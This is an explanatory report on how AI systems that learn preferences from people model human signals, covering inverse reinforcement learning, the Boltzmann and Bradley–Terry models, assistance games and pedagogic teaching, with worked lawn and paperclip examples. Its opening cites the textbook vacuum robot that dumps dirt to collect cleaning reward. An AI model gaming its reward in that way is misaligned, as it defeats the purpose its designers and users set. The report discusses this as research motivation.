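# Fixed or strategic: how an AI that learns from people should model the way they communicate

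## The choice between a fixed and a strategic model

In preference learning, an AI system works out what a person wants from evidence the person supplies, such as a demonstration, a rating, a correction or a sentence. Researchers took this route because hand-written objectives go wrong easily. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for every act of cleaning, and so does best by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. One established technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), takes demonstrations and looks for the reward function, a numerical score over outcomes, that the person's actions appear to serve.

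An AI that learns from people (a "learner" from here on) receives their signals but never observes the wants behind them. A person's communication policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that leads from their wants to their signals. The learner's designer has to assume something about this policy. A fixed model assumes that it stays the same however the learner interprets the signals. A strategic model assumes that the person chooses signals for their effect on the learner. The same signal can mean quite different things under the two assumptions.

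### Why behaviour needs a model of the person

Suppose someone walks along the pavement beside a lawn. Three different explanations fit this behaviour exactly. The person may like the pavement and be good at getting what they like, they may hate it and always choose what they hate, or they may walk there regardless of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a "planner" that converts any reward function into behaviour. For every behaviour and every reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. The three stories about the walker correspond to three pairs in their paper: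 a greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person did, an anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward, and an indifferent planner with no reward at all.

More data does not resolve the ambiguity, which Armstrong and Mindermann show remains even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because the indifferent and greedy pairs are among the simplest that fit, and the reading that the person wants the exact opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible one. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

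This result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people plan, and nobody builds such an observer. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that existing methods do well on many well-specified problems. The theorem shows that a model of the person has to come from somewhere other than their behaviour, but it doesn't show which model to pick. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) adds that an observer who knows both the behaviour and the planner can deduce the preferences. The paper posits this without proving it, and it cannot hold for every planner, because the behaviour of a person who ignores their own preferences reveals nothing about those preferences.

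Changing how a learner models a person can reverse its conclusion about what that person prefers. In episodes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), someone eats at a donut store more often than at a vegetarian café. A learner that equates frequent choice with liking would conclude that the person prefers donuts. A model that allows for plans that shift over time gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% agreed, plus or minus 7 points. They were almost evenly split, whereas simple counting would predict near-unanimity for donuts.

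In probability terms, the model of the person is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Write θ for a preference, d for a signal and P(θ) for the prior, the learner's belief before the signal arrives. The belief afterwards is

P(θ | d) = p(d | θ) · P(θ) / Σ p(d | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over all candidate preferences θ′. The denominator only makes the beliefs add up to one, so the belief in θ is proportional to p(d | θ) times the prior. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that first appeared in 2016, apply the rule in this form to demonstrations, with equal prior weight on every reward function.

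The contentious part is p(d | θ), the probability that a person who wants θ would send the signal d. Bayes' rule does not supply this probability, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to the possible planners. The designer therefore chooses a p and hopes that it matches π, the communication policy the person actually follows. If the two differ, the learner's model is misspecified.

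### Fixed and strategic policies

A fixed policy, π(d | θ), takes a preference θ and returns a probability for each signal d. A strategic policy, π(d | θ, L), also takes L, the learner's rule for turning signals into beliefs and actions. If the learner's rule changes, the strategic policy's probabilities may change too, while the fixed policy's stay the same.

A fixed policy can be unwise or unpredictable. For example, a person with a fixed policy might err at random or always overrate today's pleasures. The popular Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value to the person, is also fixed. The human model in *AssistanceZero* (2025) is fixed too. It makes a person's actions depend on the state of the world and their preferences, and leaves out the history of the interaction for simplicity.

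Recommender systems usually assume that users' behaviour is "exogenous", meaning that it doesn't depend on the algorithm, according to Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023). On this assumption, a viewer who skips a video would have skipped it whichever algorithm had recommended it. The paper contrasts this with a Facebook user who finds a post interesting but doesn't click on it, for fear that one click will fill the feed with similar posts. Under a fixed model, the missing click is evidence of boredom, whereas under a strategic model it may mean only that the user wants a varied feed. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) likewise recognises that what users reveal can change with the algorithm even when their preferences don't.

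The difference also affects whether a company can reuse its data after it replaces its algorithm. Data from people with fixed policies remain good, but strategic people respond to the algorithm, so their data depend on the one that collected them. Cen and colleagues show that a platform can mispredict behaviour under a new algorithm when it relies on such data.

### Literal and pedagogic people

People who know that someone is learning from them have a reason to act strategically, often to help the learner. Ho and colleagues give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who only wants dinner works efficiently and avoids contaminating other food. In front of a complete beginner, the same cook might make a point of washing their hands where the beginner can see, to show what matters in the task.

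The efficient cook is a literal person, someone who acts on their preferences as if no learner were watching. The cook with the conspicuous hand-washing is a pedagogic person, who shares the learner's goal and picks signals that teach the learner. A literal learner assumes that the person is literal when interpreting signals, and a pedagogic learner assumes that the person is pedagogic. Some papers call the pedagogic learner "pragmatic". One of them, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), arranges all four as a ladder. At the bottom is a "solipsistic" human who attends only to the task. A naïve robot interprets that human, a pedagogic human anticipates the naïve robot, and a pragmatic robot interprets the pedagogic human. The ladder could continue in the same way, but most work on the subject stops there.

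In game theory, a best response is the policy that earns one party the most reward given the other party's policy. An assistance game is a game in which a person and an AI share one reward that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

In that setting, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, IRL is the learner's best response to an expert who acts as if no robot existed. They also prove that in some games the person's best response to that learner differs from the expert's behaviour. The person does better to give up a little reward during the demonstration if the learner earns more afterwards from what it has learned. A learner that takes demonstrations literally therefore gives people a reason to stop demonstrating literally, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced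 users to do so. This prediction is based on incentives, and experiments are needed to test whether real people follow it.

### The lawn, with numbers

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a small example that shows how far the two interpretations can diverge. A robot knows that the pavement is always fine to walk on, but not whether the grass is. It observes one demonstration from a person who does know. If the prior probability that grass is allowed is 1/2, the two kinds of person behave as follows.

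| | If grass is allowed | If grass is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | grass or pavement, 1/2 each | pavement |
| Pedagogic person | always grass | pavement |

When both surfaces are fine, the literal person has no reason to favour either, but the pedagogic person has a reason to walk on the grass, because only that can show that grass is allowed.

Now the person takes the pavement. For the literal learner, the probability of this signal is 1/2 if grass is allowed and 1 if it is forbidden, so Bayes' rule gives

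(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

for "grass is allowed". For the pedagogic learner the first likelihood is 0, because a teacher with permission to walk on the grass would have used it. The result is

(0 × 1/2) / (0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0.

If the person had stepped on the grass, both learners would have been certain that grass is allowed. They disagree only when the person steps on the pavement, because the pedagogic learner treats not stepping on the grass as a message.

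The prior does little to narrow the gap between the two learners. If both start at 9/10 that grass is allowed, the literal learner drops to 9/11, or about 0.82, while the pedagogic one still drops to 0. Repetition narrows the gap slowly. From an even prior, if a literal person chooses afresh each time, a second walk on the pavement takes the literal learner from 1/3 to 1/5 and a third takes it to 1/9, but no number of walks takes it to 0. The pedagogic learner reaches 0 after one walk and cannot recover from it. If the same person steps on the grass the next day, no preference in the learner's model would produce both walks, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Practical models avoid this by giving every action at least a small probability, but the pedagogic assumption itself still makes the inference strong.

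Each learner is right about its own kind of person. If a pedagogic learner watches a literal person who may use the grass but happens to take the pavement, it becomes certain of something false. A literal learner watching a pedagogic person stays at 1/3 even though the walk is conclusive evidence. Milli and Dragan describe these inferences as too strong and too weak, respectively. They also prove that, in any game where person and learner share a payoff, a pedagogic learner with a literal person does no better than a literal learner with a pedagogic person. This result requires that each learner plays a best response to the person it assumes, and that teaching the literal learner earns at least as high a payoff as acting literally.

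### Teaching, responding and sharing an aim

The word "strategic" easily conflates three questions: whether the person is trying to teach, whether they respond to the learner they actually face, and whether their aims match the learner's. The answer can be yes to one and no to another.

Milli and Dragan's pedagogic person tries to teach, but always chooses signals for an imagined literal learner, L₀, even when the real learner is pedagogic. In the notation above, their policy is π(d | θ, L₀). The person is strategic in the sense that they choose signals for an intended effect, but their policy meets the definition of a fixed one because it doesn't depend on the real learner. The pedagogic learner can therefore run Bayes' rule as usual, with a different likelihood. A person who adjusts to the real learner poses a harder problem, because the designer's choice of learner then changes the behaviour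 that the learner has to interpret.

Real teachers can misjudge their pupil too. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in the first, blue in the second and green in either. The paper models a biased teacher who keeps sorting red and blue cards and neglects the cards that would rule out a competing rule about shape or number. This teacher means well but is wrong about what the learner already knows. In a study with usable data from 30 participants, teachers chose more informative cards when the learner tracked their beliefs about what it knew and spoke up when those beliefs seemed mistaken.

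Teaching a robot as if it were naïve sometimes does no harm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of assistance games in which each goal ends up with its own action that reveals it, and signalling carries no penalty. They find that in these games, a perfectly rational person who teaches for the naïve robot also plays a best response to the pragmatic robot, but they do not claim this for assistance games in general.

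Whether the two sides share aims is a separate question. Cen and colleagues give the user and the platform separate payoffs, which may or may not align. One of their examples is an Uber driver who cancels low-paying rides after learning that the algorithm does not penalise it. The driver is responding to the actual system without trying to teach it anything. Conversely, shared aims do not guarantee that the two sides understand each other. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who receive the same reward. They still have to work out over many rounds what the human's actions mean, because they start without a common language.

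| Person | Tries to teach | Responds to the actual learner | Shares its aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal person on the lawn | no | no | yes |
| Milli and Dragan's pedagogic person | yes | no | yes |
| Person playing a best response in an assistance game | where it pays | yes | yes |
| Uber driver who cancels cheap rides | no | yes | not necessarily |

The next five sections assume shared aims, as in the first three rows. The report then covers misreporting, in which a person gives false signals to pull the learner towards their own interest and away from its designer's aim.

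## Building a learner for a person with a fixed policy

If people follow a fixed policy, learning from them is a statistical problem. The designer chooses a form for π(d | θ). Most forms include a number for how erratic people are, and the designer either assumes a value or fits one to data. The learner updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule as signals arrive and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs.

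The learner can act while still uncertain about what the person wants. After one walk on the pavement, the literal learner in the lawn example assigns a probability of 1/3 to grass being allowed. Suppose a short cut over the grass benefits the person by b if it is allowed and harms them by h if it is forbidden. The short cut is worth taking only if b/3 exceeds 2h/3, which means the benefit must be more than twice the harm.

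### Inverse reinforcement learning

IRL assumes that the behaviour it learns from optimises some reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the "demonstration by expert" assumption. It determines π(d | θ), because an expert who wants θ always does what is best for θ.

Each demonstration then gives the learner a set of inequalities. If a commuter takes the river road, the reward for that road must be at least as high as the reward for every other route. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including one that scores all routes equally, so early algorithms needed a tie-break. A common one is to choose the reward function that scores the chosen route above the others by the widest margin.

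The inequalities also do not allow for mistakes. If the commuter misses a turning once, the learner rules out the commuter's true preferences, and no later demonstration can reverse this.

### The Boltzmann model

Since the late 2000s, researchers have commonly handled mistakes with the Boltzmann model. Write r(d, θ) for the value of option d to a person who wants θ. The model is

π(d | θ) = exp(β · r(d, θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(d′, θ)),

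where the sum runs over all the options d′ that the person could have chosen. The number β sets how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach the perfect expert.

The lawn example shows how β affects the learner. Suppose forbidden grass is worth one unit less to the person than the pavement, permitted grass is worth the same as the pavement, and the learner starts by giving each possibility a probability of 1/2.

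| β | Chance that the person avoids forbidden grass | Belief that grass is allowed, after a walk on the pavement | The same belief, after a walk on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| unlimited | 100% | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Setting β too high makes the learner mistake slips for preferences, while setting it too low makes the learner slow to draw conclusions the evidence supports. But as long as β is finite, no single action can permanently rule out a preference.

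*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the designer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy of these, so it adds no further information. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. The derivation makes the model a sensible default for a designer who knows nothing else about people's errors, but it is not evidence that people err this way.

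The same formula covers many kinds of signal. According to Jeon and colleagues, the designer has to specify which options the person chose from and what robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Signal | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every path the person could have taken | the path itself |
| Comparison | the two behaviours on show | the behaviour itself |
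| Switching the robot off | switch it off, or do nothing | stopping on the spot, or carrying on |
| An instruction such as "avoid the rug" | every instruction in the robot's repertoire | the paths that fit the instruction |
| Reward or punishment | reward, or punish | what the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

The last row shows why interpretation takes some thought. Studies have found that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations, so a punishment may mean that the robot did worse than the person expected, even when its behaviour was acceptable.

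The list of options is usually a guess, and a wrong guess distorts the inference. Suppose a person switches a robot off. If the off switch was their only means of intervening, they preferred stopping to carrying on. If they could also have pushed the robot onto another path, they must also have preferred stopping to any of the available pushes. Jeon and colleagues simulated this choice in a small grid world with lava. A learner that accounted for the type of feedback the person didn't use ruled out more reward functions and made better decisions afterwards. Its advantage grew with the simulated person's skill at picking the right type, and vanished when the person picked at random.

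This example already does not fit the idea of a fixed policy neatly, because the kinds of feedback a robot can interpret affect which kind people give. The model still works if the designer correctly specifies the kinds people can choose from, since people then choose among them by an unchanging rule.

### Pairwise ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the votes, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual model of the votes is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It is the Boltzmann model with two options. With β = 1, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

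exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A is better by 1, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. It rises to 88% if A is better by 2, and is 50% if the answers are equally good.

Training reverses the calculation and infers the gap from the votes. If a share p of the voters prefer A, the implied gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), so 73 votes out of 100 imply a gap of about 1, and 90 imply a gap of 2.2. Developers rarely have a hundred votes on one pair, so they fit a neural network whose scores make the recorded votes across all pairs as probable as possible.

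The votes determine only the product of β and the gap, so if people are twice as reliable as the developer assumed, the real gap is half the estimated one. The developer also can't tell from a 73% share whether every voter was somewhat unsure or 73 voters firmly disagreed with the other 27. An answer that corrects one obvious typo might win every vote, and the fitted gap would then grow without limit unless the developer constrained it.

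This is a fixed policy because the formula depends only on the two rewards, not on what the developer will do with the vote. *AssistanceZero* likewise describes the person in RLHF as an outside source of feedback, unlike the person in an assistance game. The formula does not account for labellers who vote to steer the model, a case discussed later.

### The person as part of the environment

When the person's policy is fixed, the learner can treat them as part of its environment. They respond to each situation with certain probabilities and do not plan around the learner, so the problem has one decision-maker instead of two.

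The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state of the world depends on the current state and the action taken. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision-maker has to maintain a belief about a part of the state it cannot see, which for an AI assistant is what the person wants.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, built assistants that treat the person as following a fixed policy. In their "hidden-goal MDP", the person has a goal g, such as a folder they want to open, and takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s, g). This policy doesn't have to be a good one. After each action, the assistant multiplies its probability for each goal by π(a | s, g) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the assistant doesn't know the policy, it starts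 with a bias towards near-optimal policies and corrects its estimate as it watches the person.

According to *AssistanceZero*, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) showed that, for assistance games in general, finding the learner's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. Designers can therefore use any POMDP method, and the learner can start helping before it has finished learning. It can judge whether an answer would be useful enough to justify asking a question, or postpone a step until the person's behaviour has made their wishes clearer.

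Planning for a person with a fixed policy takes much less computation than planning for both parties, because the learner chooses only among its own actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reduce an assistance game to a POMDP, but the decision-maker in theirs is an imaginary coordinator who gives the person a complete rule for what to do under each possible preference. With four actions and ten possible preferences, the coordinator has to consider 4¹⁰ (over a million) rules for the person at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) sets out to remove this exponential growth.

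The one-sided problem can still be very hard. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects an efficient general method for solving it. However, their proof relies on a person whose actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas real users usually reveal their goals sooner.

For an easier class of problems, they prove that a simple method works well. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant makes an offer, such as a shortcut to a folder. The person accepts any offer that suits their goal and loses nothing if an offer is useless. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything it has seen, and makes the offer that would suit the largest share of them, weighted by how likely each goal was at the start. Every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the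 person refuses at most nine offers, because ten halvings would leave less than one folder.

A person who accepts good offers is responding to the assistant, but their policy is still fixed, because they would react to the shortcut on the screen in the same way whatever the assistant inferred from their reaction. A strategic person might turn down a useful shortcut to correct the assistant's idea of where they are going.

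### People who are still learning what they like

A fixed policy can also produce behaviour that changes over time. Someone who always orders the dish that has tasted best so far will order different dishes as they eat more meals. A learner that assumes the person already knows which dish they like best will misread the early orders.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem with four slot machines, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person asks for a machine, and a robot sees the request and plays whichever machine it chooses. The person sees the payout but the robot doesn't, so it can learn about the machines only from the person's requests.

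If the person knows the best machine and only slips occasionally, the robot can play the machine the person has requested most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the game lasts. The same robot can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose the better of two machines pays nothing on the first try. A person who always follows past results goes back to the familiar machine, the robot counts those requests as evidence, and neither tries the better machine again. Chan and colleagues prove that in some games such a pair keeps losing reward at a steady rate forever. A robot that occasionally tries every machine avoids this problem, as long as the person asks most often for the machine with the best record.

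They then trained robots to assist people who follow five different learning rules. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the person playing alone.

| How the person learns | Robot knows the learning rule | Robot assumes the person already knows the best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best machine so far (ε-greedy) | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
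| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might be good, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal planner (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning left people following four of the five rules worse off than with no help. The near-optimal planner did worse with help even when the robot was correctly informed, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. For three of the rules, the robot that ignored learning gave the true payout rates less weight after five requests than before it had seen any.

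Staying after a win and switching after a loss, the strategy in the second row of the table, works poorly for someone playing alone, because they abandon good machines after every piece of bad luck. But a robot that knows the rule can work out each payout from the person's next request, and can then choose machines as well as if it had seen the payouts itself. With this help, the average loss relative to always playing the best machine fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best unassisted strategy achieved. People who follow this rule are easier to help than some better players because their requests communicate the payouts well, even though they aren't trying to communicate. Across the strategies, the more a person's first five requests revealed about the best machine, the smaller the assisted loss (a correlation of −0.82).

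A robot can sometimes help a person whose learning rule differs from the one it was trained for. The robot trained for the ε-greedy person also helped the other three imperfect learners, but the robot trained for the near-optimal planner harmed every type except the upper-credible-limit learner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all these people were simulations with simple rules, so the sizes of the gains and losses may not carry over to real users. The trap with the unlucky machine is more general, because it requires only that a person gives up on an option too early and the robot mistakes this for dislike.

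### Fitting the model to real people

A designer who distrusts textbook formulas can try to learn the human policy from data. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah said he had tried this with deep learning because listing every human bias by hand seemed too hard. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what this approach can learn from behaviour alone. That limit does not apply if the researchers already know what the people in their data want.

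*AssistanceZero* takes advantage of this. In its version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the AI assistant cannot see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. They knew the goal behind every action because they had assigned the houses, so they could fit π(d | θ) directly. Nobody has such labels for preferences that people bring with them.

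The researchers compared eight models of the human builder. Two pursued only reward, and one of those approximated the Boltzmann model. Three imitated the recorded players, and three combined imitation with planning ahead, using a method called piKL. The table shows the two reward-only models and the versions of the others that learned from all 18 sessions. Its second column gives the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts what people do when they build alone.

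| Human model | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | House complete after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, roughly Boltzmann | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 1.89 means that the model typically gave about 15% probability to the action the person took. A uniform guess over the game's 20,000 or so actions would score about 10 on the same scale, and the approximate Boltzmann model did worse than that. This is a serious failure for the most popular model of human behaviour, but it is only weak evidence about how well the formula describes voting between two answers, which is a very different task.

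Imitation predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding planning slightly reduced accuracy but brought the pace close to real people's. The researchers chose this combined model to train their final assistant.

Even with the human model fixed, the POMDP was hard to solve. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced assistants that built at most 7% of the house. The researchers' algorithm trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search ahead. Its assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

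Real people also needed significantly fewer building actions with the final assistant than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated the expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest.

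All eight human models respond to the assistant in a limited way, because they act on the current state of the building, including any blocks the assistant has placed. The imitation models also use the history of the session, which made their predictions more accurate, although the paper's formal definition leaves history out. Some of them learned from sessions with a helper, so they may have picked up how people behave when they have one. But the researchers froze each model before training an assistant on it, so none of the simulated builders can discover that a particular assistant understands a certain gesture and start using it more often.

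An assistant's best response to a fixed person can only be as good as that person's signals allow. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding standard, comparing the results the human and assistant achieve with those of the best pair of policies they could have followed together. By that standard, even a perfect response to a fixed person can fall short, because the person could have sent clearer signals.

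## Building a learner for a person who teaches

People who know that a learner is watching can send it clearer signals, and a learner that expects this can infer more from each one. Designing such a learner is circular, because the best signal depends on how the learner will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how the person chose the signal. One approach is to start with a person who doesn't tailor their signals to the learner, then update each party's policy in turn to respond to the other's latest one. Another is to treat the person and the learner as a team and search for the pair of policies that gives the team the highest reward.

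### Climbing from the literal person

After a walk on the pavement, the literal learner in the lawn example gives "grass is allowed" a probability of 1/3. Suppose a teacher knows this and picks each surface with a probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the truth. If grass is allowed, that belief would be 1 after a walk on the grass and 1/3 after a walk on the pavement. The teacher therefore walks on the pavement with probability (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. If grass is forbidden, the teacher always walks on the pavement.

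A learner that expects this teacher uses different likelihoods in Bayes' rule. From an even prior, one walk on the pavement lowers its probability that grass is allowed to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5. The literal learner needs two walks to reach that value. A teacher who faces this new learner has even less reason to take the pavement when grass is allowed, and the next learner can be built to expect that teacher, and so on.

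| Round | Chance that the person takes the pavement when grass is allowed | Learner's belief that grass is allowed, after a walk on the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

The limit is a fixed point, so another round would change nothing. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic person reaches it in one step, because this person always chooses the most informative surface instead of just being more likely to choose it.

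A designer can also skip the climb and solve for the fixed point directly. Write L(θ | d) for the learner's belief in θ after signal d, and ∝ for "is proportional to". The two policies then have to satisfy

π(d | θ) ∝ L(θ | d) and L(θ | d) ∝ π(d | θ) · P(θ)

at the same time. Researchers call this cooperative inference. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, take the idea from a model of human teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014). Teachers in that model can't see exactly what the learner believes, so they estimate it from the learner's earlier responses, and the model treats their errors as noise in their choice of signal. The equations can have several solutions, in which case the two parties still need to settle on the same one.

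These equations assume a teacher who wants the learner to believe the truth, whether or not the learner will ever use it. But most people who instruct a robot want it to do something, and will teach it only as much as that requires.

### The assistance game

An assistance game makes the person's own reward the goal of both parties. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by the following parts:

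- a set S of states of the world, which both parties can see
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and one for the robot, A_R
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible preferences, with a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) for each preference θ
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and the preference
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

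At the start, chance draws a state and a preference from P₀. Both parties know P₀, but only the person sees θ. In each round both observe the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The person's policy may depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, and the robot's policy only on what has happened. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

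where the sum runs over the rounds t.

This sum includes no reward for teaching or learning in themselves. The person teaches when a better-informed robot will make up for the reward lost by teaching, and the robot learns because it can then earn more reward. Sharing a reward also doesn't give the robot the person's appetites. If someone's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot aims to get coffee for them, not for itself.

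Planning for two parties who each have private information is extremely hard in general. The assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so neither party needs the rest of the history. However, this pair describes what two parties could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ, and a customer and a newly bought robot have made no such agreement.

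### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of an office that needs paperclips and staples to show that expert demonstrations can be the wrong choice. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes either two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes either 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

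The robot learns nothing more once it starts work, so its best response is the one that suits the average of the θ values it still considers possible. Hadfield-Menell (2021) restates the example in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, where a literal expert makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above 1/2, and one of each if it is exactly 1/2. After seeing two staples, the robot knows that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with an average of 1/4. It expects 90 × 3/4 = 67.5 from making 90 staples and 50 from making 50 of each, so it makes the staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips, and 50 of each after seeing one of each.

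A person who knows these replies can add up what each demonstration is worth.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 90θ | 92θ |

Making one of each becomes better than making only staples when θ rises above 41/92, or about 0.446, where 92(1 − θ) = 51. Making only paperclips becomes best when θ rises above 51/92, or about 0.554, where 92θ = 51. Between these values the person should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, for example, making one of each instead of only staples lowers the value of what the person makes in the demonstration by 0.02, but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50.

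The robot's best replies stay the same, because two staples now imply an average θ of about 0.22 and one of each still implies 1/2. The process that started from the literal person therefore stops after one round of teaching. Hadfield-Menell calls the result a pedagogic equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. All of the gain comes from the change in the person's policy.

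Teaching adds very little on average. With a literal expert, the pair earns 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 92 × 3/4 = 69. Teaching improves on this only when θ lies between the two thresholds, a range that covers 10/92 of its possible values. The improvement is 5 at θ = 1/2 and falls linearly to zero at each threshold, so it adds ½ × 10/92 × 5 = 25/92 to the average, raising it to about 69.27.

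Even a robot that could read θ directly would raise the average to only about 69.28, so there was little more to gain. The example settles a point of principle, but a designer who wants to know how much teaching helps has to look at richer tasks. The example also shows how teaching for reward differs from teaching for belief. The person doesn't try to tell the robot whether θ is 0.1 or 0.2, because the robot would make 90 staples either way.

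### Demonstrations on a map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that navigates a grid. A person steers it for the first half of the time, then it restarts from a random square and steers itself. The reward at each square depends on how close the square is to 3 or 10 known points, and only the person knows which points are good and which are bad.

An expert drives straight to the best spot and stays there, which teaches the robot where that spot is but little else. In one of the examples, an instructive demonstration visits both of the areas with high reward, and the robot ends up with a much better map. To generate such demonstrations, the researchers had the simulated person choose the path τ that maximises

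φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) records how much each point features in the path, and the first term is the reward for taking that path. The second term penalizes a path whose record differs from φ_θ, the average record the robot would expect from someone who wants θ. The number η sets how much present reward the person will give up to teach.

The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward settings, for both 3 and 10 points. The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true rewards. They improved the robot's estimates of the rewards most with 3 points, which suggests that simpler preferences are easier to teach. But both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one was designed around the robot's learning algorithm, which ordinary users don't know.

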